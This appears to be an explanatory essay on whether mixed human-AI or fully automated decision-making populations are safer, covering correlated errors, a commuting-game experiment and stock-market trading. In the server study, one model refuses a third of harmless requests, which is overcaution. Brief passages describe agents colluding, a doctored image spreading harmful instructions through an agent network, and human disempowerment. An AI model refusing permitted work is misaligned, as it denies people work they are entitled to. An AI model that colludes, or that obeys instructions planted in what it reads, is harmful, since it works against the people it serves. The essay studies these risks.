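# Mixed human and AI populations or fully automated ones: which is safer?

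## What is being compared, and how shared errors add up

Many systems have no single controller. Traders set prices on a stock exchange, drivers set the pace on a road, and loan officers decide how much credit a town gets, each watching what their peers do. AI agents, programs that pursue a task without step-by-step instructions, have begun to take over these roles. Companies and regulators can keep some people among the decision-makers or let agents replace everyone, and it is not obvious which is safer.

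Suppose ten banks in one city lend to small shops. At each bank a loan officer decides on the applications, and a shop rejected by one bank can try another. The banks then get an AI agent that judges applications better than a typical officer. They could install it at all ten banks, or at seven and keep officers at the other three. The officers make more mistakes than the agent, but they also make different ones. If the agent misjudges every restaurant in the city, the restaurants can still apply to the three banks that kept their officers.

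A population here means all the decision-makers who act in one shared system and affect one another's results. It is mixed if people and automated agents both make the ordinary decisions, and fully automated if agents make all of them. The AI share is the fraction of decision-makers that are automated, which is 70% in the city that keeps three officers.

People can remain in the system as participants or supervisors. The loan officer is a participant, who makes ordinary decisions inside the system. A risk manager who reads the weekly totals and can stop all lending is a supervisor, whose judgment matters only if something looks wrong in time. Ten agents under a risk manager are still a fully automated population, even if the banks say there is a human in the loop. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations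 that run several agents at once, mentions people as supervisors, team members and decision points, but focuses on how the agents affect one another.

### The arguments for each choice

The usual case for automated systems is that people are slow and make mistakes. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, judged that such systems almost certainly already run too fast for people to control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that agents work without fatigue, that a firm can copy a trained one for the cost of the computing, and that companies with strict human oversight would probably lose out to companies without it. Both works present these points as warnings. A bank may automate because its rivals do, but that isn't evidence that automation is safer. Without error rates from actual systems,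 the case for automation on safety grounds is weak.

Automation might also improve coordination. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a personnel agent handling a new employee talks directly to the agents for computer access and payroll, which could save a good deal of messaging between departments. But coordination is welcome only where outsiders want it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures among agents into three types: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they ought to compete, as when sellers stop undercutting one another.

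The opposing worry is monoculture, a population whose members run on the same model or on models that behave alike. The word comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole region's crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can also make results worse in normal times, when the farming analogy suggests they would be better.

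In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with some error, and the firms, in random order, hire the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though both would do better on average if both kept their human evaluators. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

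The second firm's choice explains the result. If the firms share a ranking, the second firm gets the second name on it because the first firm has taken the top one, whereas with its own ranking it can assess everyone left independently. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either is better, on average, than the second name on the same ranking. This makes the independent assessment more valuable. The other condition is that a firm does better when it chooses after a less accurate rival, because that rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

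The loss from sharing an algorithm looks small in the examples that Kleinberg and Raghavan computed. With three candidates and bell-shaped noise, the firms lose about 4% at one setting, and with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The loss also depends on the form of the errors. In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and with fifteen candidates and a different kind of noise, the second firm can do better by sharing. Once the algorithm is accurate enough, the loss disappears because both firms hire from a nearly correct list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which bounds the loss in a hiring market with advice, concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. On this evidence, the everyday harm from monoculture is probably modest, and most of the argument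 against it has to rest on the rare bad case.

Hammond and colleagues are mainly concerned with that case. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones and inherit the same biases and security holes. When agents replace people in a network, the network can also become larger, faster and more densely connected, which gives errors more ways to spread. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents through routine exchanges. When many members fail at once from a common cause, it is called a correlated failure. Reid and colleagues call it monoculture collapse when the cause is a shared weakness. Another cause is conformity bias, their term for agents reinforcing one another's mistakes when they ought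 to check them.

The remaining argument for keeping people is mostly about leverage, not errors. Kulveit and colleagues hold that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because these systems need people to run. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to keep its citizens represented. If this is right, a few human supervisors who can switch the AI off are a poor substitute for a human workforce, because they lack the leverage of workers who can walk out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers a mechanism-based critique of this scenario and a similar one, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on incentives and history,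 and a single market or road is too small to test it.

### Why more members stop helping

Whether different mistakes can be worth more than fewer mistakes is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let each of N members estimate the same quantity, for instance the share of restaurant loans that will fail next year, and let the city's total lending follow the average estimate. The members' errors have mean zero and the same variance σ², which is the average squared error. Every pair of members has the same error correlation ρ, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly two decision-makers tend to err in the same direction on the same occasion. To get the variance of the average error, add up N variances and N(N−1) covariances of size ρσ² and divide by N²:

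Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

As N grows, the term (1−ρ)/N approaches zero, leaving ρσ², the shared-error floor. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2, ten members reduce the variance from 1 to 0.28, and a thousand reduce it to about 0.20. With ρ = 0.7, ten members reduce it to 0.73 and a thousand to about 0.70, so the last 990 members lower it by only about 0.03.

Statisticians have long used the formula as a design rule. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* describes a method that averages hundreds of decision trees and lets each tree consider only a few randomly chosen variables at each split. This restriction makes the trees less alike, and the correlations between them are typically 0.05 or lower, which is hard to achieve with ten copies of one agent.

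The formula can also be read as the number of independent members the group is worth. When all correlations equal ρ, N members are worth N / [1 + (N−1)ρ] independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such upper limits tend to be remarkably low. However many members join, the group is worth at most five independent members at ρ = 0.2 and about 1.4 at ρ = 0.7. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of roughly 0.7 among AI traders on one model.

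Using models from different suppliers does not necessarily prevent shared errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasting models from three companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range within human crowds. But human experts' opinions can also be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect correlations of 0.60 between staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures overstate how correlated the experts' errors are, because good experts agree partly by being right. Still, experts share data and training, so some of their agreement must be shared error.

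According to *Combining Forecasts* (2020), forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and independence comes from different data or different methods. A practical test for each of the three loan officers is therefore whether they use data or methods that the agent doesn't. An officer who knows the street and has seen the shop empty at noon has data the agent lacks, while one who reads the same credit file less carefully mostly adds noise.

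### A few people among many agents

Now let a large population have an AI share a. Within each group the individual errors average out, which leaves the floor V_A for the agents and the floor V_H for the people. Write c for the covariance of the two shared errors, which is positive when agents and people tend to be wrong in the same direction. The variance of the whole population's average error is then

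V(a) = a²V_A + (1−a)²V_H + 2a(1−a)c

To see what the first few people do, write h = 1−a for their share and rearrange:

V = V_A − 2h(V_A − c) + h²(V_A + V_H − 2c)

When h is small, h² is much smaller, so the middle term determines whether the variance rises or falls. V_H does not appear in that term, so adding a few people lowers the variance exactly when c is smaller than V_A, however badly the people would do on their own. The last bracket is the variance of the difference between the two groups' errors and cannot be negative, so if c is larger than V_A, any share of humans raises the variance.

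Agents with an individual variance of 0.65 and a correlation of 0.77 would have a floor of about V_A = 0.5, and people with an individual variance of 6 and a correlation of 0.2 would have a floor of V_H = 1.2. A single person would have about nine times the variance of a single agent, and even a very large crowd of people would do worse than the agents.

| Human share | Variance if c = 0.1 | Variance if c = 0.6 |
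| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.435 | 0.525 |
| 27% | 0.393 | 0.590 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.725 |
| 100% | 1.200 | 1.200 |

With c = 0.1, variance is lowest when the human share is (V_A − c) / (V_A + V_H − 2c) = 0.4/1.5, or about 27%. The variance is then about 0.39, a fifth below full automation. The mixed population has lower variance than full automation until people make up about 53% of it. With c = 0.6, any human share raises the variance. These two values of c correspond to correlations of 0.13 and 0.77 between the two groups' shared errors. Adding some people lowers the variance if the correlation is below about 0.65, so people can share quite a lot of the agents' blind spots and still help.

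Hogarth similarly concluded in 1978, according to Broomell and Budescu, that adding an expert who lowers a panel's average correlation can help more than adding one with a better individual record. Under the "Diversification Pays" theorem in *Combination of Forecasts*, the best mix of two unbiased methods is never worse than the better method alone, but that mix may give one method a negative weight. With c = 0.6, for example, the ideal human share is minus 20%. A negative weight is possible when combining forecasts, but not when deciding how many loan officers ten banks should employ.

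The formula leaves out constant bias. If every agent overestimates repayment by the same amount each year, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and people help only if they lack the bias or lean the other way. The formula also leaves out how agents and people react to each other. If the officers see the agent's score first and move a fraction k of the way toward it, a human share h has the effect of a share h(1−k). For example, a city where officers at half the banks move halfway toward the agent's score gets the same diversity as a city where officers at a quarter of the banks decide without seeing it. Other reactions are harder to put in a formula. People may learn to exploit the agents or grow careless around them, and then V_A, V_H and c all change with the AI share, and the effect can be learned only by observation.

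### Averaging, redundancy and weakest link

All of this assumes that the average is what matters. That is true of the total credit in the city, where one bank's excess can offset another's caution. But a sound shop that needs a loan needs only one bank to recognise that it is sound. This structure is called redundancy, because one bank can catch another's error. If a thief wants to get into the payment system that the banks share, one careless bank is enough, so the structure is weakest link.

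A population can be good at one of these and bad at another. Suppose the agent errs on 10% of cases and its ten copies always err together, while each officer errs independently on 20% of cases. In the fully automated city, a sound shop has a 10% chance of being refused by all ten banks. In the mixed city, with three officers, the chance is 0.1 × 0.2³, or 0.08%. If the errors are security lapses instead, at least one bank lapses on 10% of occasions in the automated city and on 1 − 0.9 × 0.8³, or 54%, in the mixed city. Diversity can help with averaging and redundancy, but it can hurt in a weakest-link system because each new kind of decision-maker adds another way to fail.

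Real correlations fall between these extremes. If two members have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability p² + ρp(1−p), and at least one errs with probability 2p minus that amount. A higher correlation therefore raises the probability of failure under redundancy, where both must err, and lowers it by the same amount under weakest link, where one error is enough.

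Redundancy can make it likely that at least one model is right, even when averaging the models' answers gives the wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option, so the wrong answer often won the vote. Someone who could recognise the right answer could have used it, but a vote only counts how many models chose each option. More accurate models may not be better backups for each other, either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of tests two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors even when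 they came from different companies.

Supervision is a form of redundancy and has the same limit. A risk manager who learns about the loans from the agent's own summary will tend to miss what the agent missed. Chains of handovers, by contrast, are close to weakest-link systems, since later members can rarely restore what an earlier one lost. Hammond and colleagues had the old model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions the model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

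### How to measure safety

The obvious measure of safety is average harm, such as losses per loan, crashes per mile or wrong diagnoses per patient. The fully automated city is safer by this measure, with 10% of applications wrongly refused, compared with 13% in the city with three officers.

Tail loss is the size of the loss in the rare worst outcomes. If ten banks each lend far too much in one year out of ten, independently, they will practically never all do so in the same year. If copies of one agent run all ten banks, they will do so together about once a decade, though the average number of reckless banks per year is one in both cases. Begin and colleagues found this pattern in their simulated markets, where the agents were all right or all wrong much more often than independent agents would have been. Agents can also be dangerous together when none is dangerous alone, as in a toy model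 by Manheim where each agent pushes a system too little to break it, but their combined push does break it.

Mixed and automated populations can also differ in who bears the harm. In the automated city, the same shops get all the wrongful refusals, so one sound shop in ten cannot borrow anywhere, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the mixed city. Kleinberg and Raghavan raise the same concern about job applicants whom every employer rejects because the employers all use the same algorithm. Harm may also fall on the people who remain as participants, if the agents learn to profit from their slower reactions, or on passengers, customers and patients who make none of the decisions.

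## A two-road commuting game with human, AI and mixed groups

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran the same commuting game with people, with AI agents and with mixtures of the two. Each morning, N commuters choose between two identical roads without seeing the traffic. If n of them take a road, the drive takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. That is about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 if the commuters split evenly and 100 if they all take the same one. Commuters do well by acting differently from one another, so a population whose members all react alike should do badly.

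The average travel time depends only on the split. If a share p takes the first road, the average is

p(20 + 80p) + (1−p)(20 + 80(1−p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

The lowest possible average is therefore 60 minutes. If each commuter flipped a coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes in a group of 50 and 62.0 in a group of 20, where random splits tend to be less even.

### Four messages to fifty agents

The main AI groups consisted of 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, without its extended reasoning mode. Every morning the researchers sent the model a separate prompt for each agent. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's road and travel time on the last five days, a phrase about how much it minded delays, and the day's traffic message. It also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The agents could not talk to each other.

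Ezaki and colleagues compared four conditions, with ten 60-day runs of each. Some groups got no report, some saw both roads' travel times from the day before, and some got a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The rest got the same tip followed by a warning that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to that road, which might then become congested.

| Daily message | Average travel time (min) | Agents changing road each day | Agents taking the road that was less crowded the day before |
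| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 7% | 4% |

Without a report, the agents moved to the emptier road together. One run began with a random split of 21 to 29, which became 29 to 21 the next day. All 29 agents on the slower road then left it, while only two left the faster one, making the split 2 to 48. From then on, the crowd moved back and forth between the roads. Reporting the previous day's travel times reduced these swings, and the tip happened to divide the agents almost evenly.

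### Why the warned agents stayed on the crowded road

One added sentence raised the average commute from 64 to 95 minutes. About 96% of the warned agents used the same road, and in all ten runs they were still crowding it on day 100. When 47 cars take one road and 3 take the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth car on the other road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving almost 69 minutes.

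Switching roads saves time only if not too many others switch on the same morning. From a 47-to-3 split, an agent gains by leaving the crowded road if at most 21 of the other 46 leave with it. If more leave, the other road becomes slower. The warned agents chose as if more than 21 others would leave, which never happened because the others made the same prediction. In one run, 89% of the one-sentence reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons may not reflect how the model reached its choice, but they are consistent with the agents' behavior.

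The agents mostly kept making this mistake as the days went on. In matching groups of 20 agents, they switched roads after only 3% of their slow days, and the few that reached the fast road went back to the crowded one the next morning. When the researchers added both roads' travel times from the previous day to the warning, the average fell only to 86 minutes.

The researchers also changed the message halfway through some runs. When the warning replaced the travel times, no agent took the recommended road the next morning, and everyone spent 100 minutes on the other. When travel times replaced the warning, between 96% and 100% of agents immediately switched to the empty road and jammed it. Average travel times then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. The jam therefore depended on the current message and could form or clear within days.

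The time lost above 60 minutes has two parts. Let f be the share of agents that take the road that was less crowded the day before. Then

time lost = 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f from day to day]

Under the warning, f averaged 0.04 and hardly varied, so nearly all of the loss came from the first part. Adding more agents of the same kind would not reduce this constant bias. Under the tip alone, the first part added 0.4 minutes and the second added about 4, compared with 0.8 for independent coin flips, so even these agents moved together to some extent.

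### People alone

For comparison, 240 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform, played for 40 days in twelve rooms of 20. Each earned £4.50 plus up to £2 for short travel times. Players in six rooms read the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. Players in the other six read the tip and warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. GPT groups of the same size, playing for the same number of days, averaged 73 and 96 minutes.

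Ezaki and colleagues then measured how often each person or agent took the road that had been less crowded the day before. The expected spread in the table is how much these rates would vary by chance if everyone in a group had the same tendency. The last column shows whether those who took this road often in the first half of the session also did so in the second.

| Group and message | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Expected spread | Correlation between halves |
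| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, travel times | 51% | 25 points | 9 points | 0.73 |
| People, tip and warning | 51% | 27 points | 9 points | 0.81 |
| Agents, travel times | 71% | 9 points | 8 points | 0.14 |
| Agents, tip and warning | 3% | 3 points | 3 points | 0.23 |

The people had stable and very different habits. Some nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it. The agents differed from one another about as much as copies of one random chooser would. Their different histories and the phrases about delay had little lasting effect on their choices.

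For the people's short drives, an average split between the two roads that stayed close to half and half mattered more than differences in their habits. The people averaged 62.0 minutes, as would 20 identical drivers who chose their road by coin flip. Stable differences of the measured size would save only about another half-minute, if people otherwise chose independently. Varied habits can produce a nearly even split, but the experiment does not show whether they did so here.

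### People among agents

In the mixed experiment, another 240 people shared 24 rooms with GPT agents, all under the tip and warning. Agents filled 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 seats in each room. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many, and the agents' prompts did not mention people.

| Agents in the room | Room average (min) | Human seats (min) | Agent seats (min) | People taking the recommended road |
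| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (separate experiment) | 61.8 | 61.8 | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |
| 20 (separate experiment) | 96 | – | 96 | – |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. With five agents on the crowded road, an even split requires ten of the 15 people (67%) to take the recommended one, and 65% did. With 15 agents, an even split is impossible unless some agents switch roads. If all the agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, for a room average of 70. The measured average of 71.0 is therefore close to the best that five people could achieve.

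Every mixed group did much better than agents alone, but none did noticeably better than people alone. This game therefore gives no reason to add such agents to a human group. It does suggest that an already largely automated system can gain a lot by keeping some people as participants.

### Prior diversity and learning

People may have helped just by bringing different habits, or they may have learned to use the road that the agents left empty. To separate the two explanations, we can roughly calculate the effect of habits alone. Suppose the five people in a room with 15 agents had taken the recommended road 51% of the time, as people did on average in the all-human rooms, and the agents had kept to their own average of 3%. The combined share would have been (5 × 0.51 + 15 × 0.03)/20 = 0.15, which gives about 60 + 160 × 0.35² = 80 minutes.

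So about 16 of the 25 minutes between the all-agent average of 96 and the measured 71 would come from having five people who chose differently from the agents, and about 9 from those people changing their behaviour. By the same calculation, with ten agents, about 27 minutes would come from prior differences and 7 from the change. The calculation ignores day-to-day variation, which would add less than a minute to the fixed-habit figures. Differences among the people also hardly matter here, because replacing them with players who chose by coin flip would have given nearly the same result.

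There is good evidence that some of the change was learning. In rooms with 15 agents, people took the recommended road 62% of the time on days 2 to 5 and 95% on days 31 to 40. The message in these rooms named the same road every day, so a person only had to find the fast road and stay on it. Across all the mixed rooms, people switched roads after 73% of slow days and 22% of fast days. In the all-human rooms with the same message, they switched after 47% of slow days and 43% of fast days.

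People did not need to know much about their opponents to do this. When asked afterwards what share of the room was AI, they guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average, when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%. They may have worked out what the agents were doing or just reacted to their own travel times. Either way, learning was easy because they saw each result within seconds and the agents never changed their habit. A loan officer who waits a year to see which loans fail doesn't get such quick feedback and has no guarantee that the agents will stay the same.

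The gains were very unequal. In rooms with 15 agents, an agent's trip took almost 37 minutes longer on average than a person's. Of the 240 people in the mixed rooms, 129 averaged under 60 minutes per trip, while no agent did. If clients bear the consequences of their agents' choices, those who delegate would do worse than those who choose their own road, and the average for the whole room would not show this difference.

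People gained from the agents' caution, as drivers might from cautious driverless cars, but the agents also did better than under full automation. They averaged 80 minutes instead of 96, because each car that leaves the crowded road in a group of 20 saves everyone still on it four minutes.

### How far the result holds

The severe jam depended on the model. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the tip and the warning with other models and settings, using five runs of 50 agents for each. They call a run frozen if one road holds at least 75% of agents on average (or the equivalent imbalance), at most 20% switch roads each day, and the same road keeps the majority for ten days in a row.

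| Model and setting | Tip (min) | Tip and warning (min) | Frozen runs with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 |
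| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 0 of 5 |

Most of these populations did not freeze, but this is weak reassurance because all of them averaged at least 70 minutes under the warning, and the Claude and Gemini groups were already slow with the tip alone. Three Claude runs missed the definition of frozen only because slightly more than 20% of agents switched. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini, but the newer GPT-6 Luna froze in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including five without any warning. A company that tested its agents with one model could therefore get a very different result after an upgrade.

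The warning's wording also mattered. A more forceful version brought GPT-5.4 mini's average to 99.8 minutes, almost the maximum, while one paraphrase of the original lowered the average to 83. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), by the same team, reports a sharper reversal among agents that moved around a circle after reading the others' positions. GPT agents lined up if they read a short numerical summary but never if they read a histogram. Claude agents, at the larger of two step sizes, lined up only if they read histograms.

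The comparison with people also has weaknesses. The researchers ran the main AI groups in August 2026, the all-human rooms in early September and the mixed rooms in mid-September. Unlike the human instructions, the agents' prompt asked them to anticipate others' reactions. This may have encouraged the agents to second-guess each other, though the same prompt gave good results with the tip alone.

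In the mixed experiment, the rooms that needed the most people were filled first, so the number of agents in a room was linked to when its participants arrived. The researchers also completed six of the 24 rooms after seeing earlier results. Imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of rooms, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1 in 256 under their main test. That test treats the sets as independent, although some shared recruitment periods. When the researchers grouped the sets that shared a period, the probability rose to 1 in 16 or 1 in 4, depending on the grouping. These are the lowest values those tests can give.

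These problems are unlikely to explain the worse traffic at 15 agents, because 15 agents on one road make an even split impossible, whoever the other players are. They cast more doubt on the estimate of learning, because people who arrived at different times may have played differently. Nobody tested rooms that combined several AI models, so it is unknown whether a second model could have done what the people did.

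### Whether variety needs people

Sending copies of one model different messages can lead them to choose different roads. In groups of 20 GPT agents, the researchers gave some the warning and the rest the previous day's travel times. The average travel time was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. In groups of 50, the best result was 63.5 minutes with 12 warned, close to what people achieved.

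About 70% of the agents that read travel times went to the previously emptier road, compared with 4% of those that read the warning. If x is the share that reads the warning, the agents split evenly between the roads when 0.70(1−x) + 0.04x = 0.5, which gives an x of about 30%. Whoever sends the messages has to know both reactions to choose this share, and the results for different models suggest that it could change with the next version.

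Random numbers can divide the agents without such tuning. In a November study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents had to run jobs on two servers. One server had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. In the controlled test, nine jobs remained with one round to go. The recovered server could take six jobs and the other server could take two, so the group could finish eight.

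All the agents received a correct record showing that the recovered server worked. Agents on four of the five models tested sent nearly every request there and finished about six jobs. Agents on the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9. Nine agents choosing independently could have averaged 7.4 jobs by each picking the recovered server 74% of the time.

The researchers then showed each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Across all 24 groups the set of prompts was identical, and only the grouping changed.

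| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

In both models, the share of requests going to the recovered server was almost the same whether agents shared a number or had different ones. The gain therefore came from agents in the same group making different choices, rather than from a change in how often they chose each server overall. This is cleaner evidence for the value of variety than the mixed commuting rooms provide, because these agents differed only in a number, while people and agents differ in many ways.

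Not every model used the number. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending everything to the recovered server, GPT-6 Luna barely changed, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule then sent agents with low numbers to the smaller server and the rest to the recovered one. This worked for Sol and Haiku, which followed the rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs, but Luna did not benefit as predicted. Sending everything to the recovered server did no harm when there was room for it, either because only six jobs were left or because there was a second round to finish them.

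*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) showed that the amount of randomness can also be a problem. It used the minority game, in which players pick one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win a point while the others lose one. The 11 players were a mix of a stronger Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a weaker one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single strong agent scored 0.11 points more per round than the weak ones, though this figure is noisy. With two or three strong agents the advantage was gone, and with six the strong agents scored 0.33 points less per round than the weak ones.

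In their model of the game, a weak agent picks a predictable side with probability ½ + ε, and a strong agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If strong agents make up a share s of the players, the expected lean toward the predictable side is 2ε(1−s) − (2q−1)s per player. It reaches zero at

s* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Above that share, the strong agents themselves crowd the road they choose. The estimates ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737 give a threshold of 14%, close to the measured 13%, although sampling error would allow anything from 7% to 25%. If strong agents make some of their choices by coin flip, the threshold rises, but they avoid losing only if they flip coins more often as their share grows.

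A private random number reduced the correlation between strong agents in groups with two or six of them, but not three, and it never restored their advantage. Few choices followed the number. Chong and colleagues ran each setting only one to three times, so this is thin evidence against random numbers. Together with the server results, though, it suggests that giving a model a random number is not enough. Designers would have to check that the model uses it, or let ordinary software make the random assignment.

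Programs simpler than language models can also spread out. In the commuting study, simple programs that learned from travel times averaged 63.5 minutes with the tip and warning, partly because they could not read the warning. But they averaged 91 minutes when they received both roads' times, because they all moved to the faster road. People stayed near 62 minutes with either message. They seem to have been more robust than the automated remedies, each of which worked only under particular conditions.

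People can also lack variety. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, asked groups of 20 to colour a network. Each player controlled one point and saw only its neighbours, and the group won when no two neighbours had the same colour. With three colours available, every player could be making the best local choice while a conflict remained somewhere. Someone then had to make things worse temporarily before the group could win.

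The researchers replaced three people with bots, simple programs that usually reduced conflicts with their neighbours but sometimes chose a colour at random. When the bots made 10% of their choices at random and held the best-connected positions, the median solving time fell from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games within the five-minute limit, against 20 of 30 for groups without bots. This was the only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position that differed clearly from people alone. Bots that never chose randomly tended to leave groups stuck, and bots that chose randomly 30% of the time created new conflicts.

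The people connected to these bots also began to vary their own choices more, which helped resolve conflicts elsewhere in the network. A further experiment found similar benefits when players knew about the bots. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems*, found that random choices can also help groups made up only of artificial agents solve similar colouring problems.

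## Floor traders at the New York Stock Exchange in 2010 and 2020

Ezaki and colleagues could choose how many people to include among the agents in their commuting game, but nobody can do that in a working stock market. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) came close to the same experiment in March 2020, when it closed its trading floor while electronic trading continued. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a less clean comparison, but it shows how a largely automated market can fail within minutes.

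### What floor traders do

At any moment, the highest price a buyer offers for a stock (the bid) is a little below the lowest price a seller will accept (the ask). The gap between them is the spread. If the bid is $49.98 and the ask is $50.02, anyone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses four cents. A market maker stands ready to buy at the bid and sell at the ask. It earns the spread but risks holding shares when the price falls. Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so a person or a program has to do this job.

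The NYSE gives each stock a designated market maker, a firm with a duty to keep trading in that stock fair and orderly. These firms work partly by hand and partly by computer. The other people on the floor are floor brokers, whom the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) describes as independent agents for investment funds, financial firms and rich individuals. Brokers seek the best price for their clients by dealing with market makers and other brokers. The number of brokers fell from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred by 2020, when about 80% of the exchange's volume was electronic. People typed some of those electronic orders, so trading away from the floor also involved both humans and machines.

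Floor traders matter most at the beginning and end of the day. At four o'clock the NYSE holds a closing auction, in which it gathers orders and fills them at a single price. Investment funds use that price to value trillions of dollars of holdings. When the floor is open, floor brokers can enter and change orders in the last ten minutes before the auction, after the deadline for almost everyone else.

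### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Worries about European government debt had already pushed American markets down that day when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It trades only on the electronic platform of CME Group, a Chicago exchange company, where no trader has to keep offering prices. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the episode in *The Flash Crash*, using records of every account's trades.

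The fund company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule keeps sales slow in a quiet market, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. If each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, the program can sell 0.09k contracts in the next minute for every one it sold. When k is above about 11, 0.09k is more than 1, so the program's own sales are enough to make it speed up.

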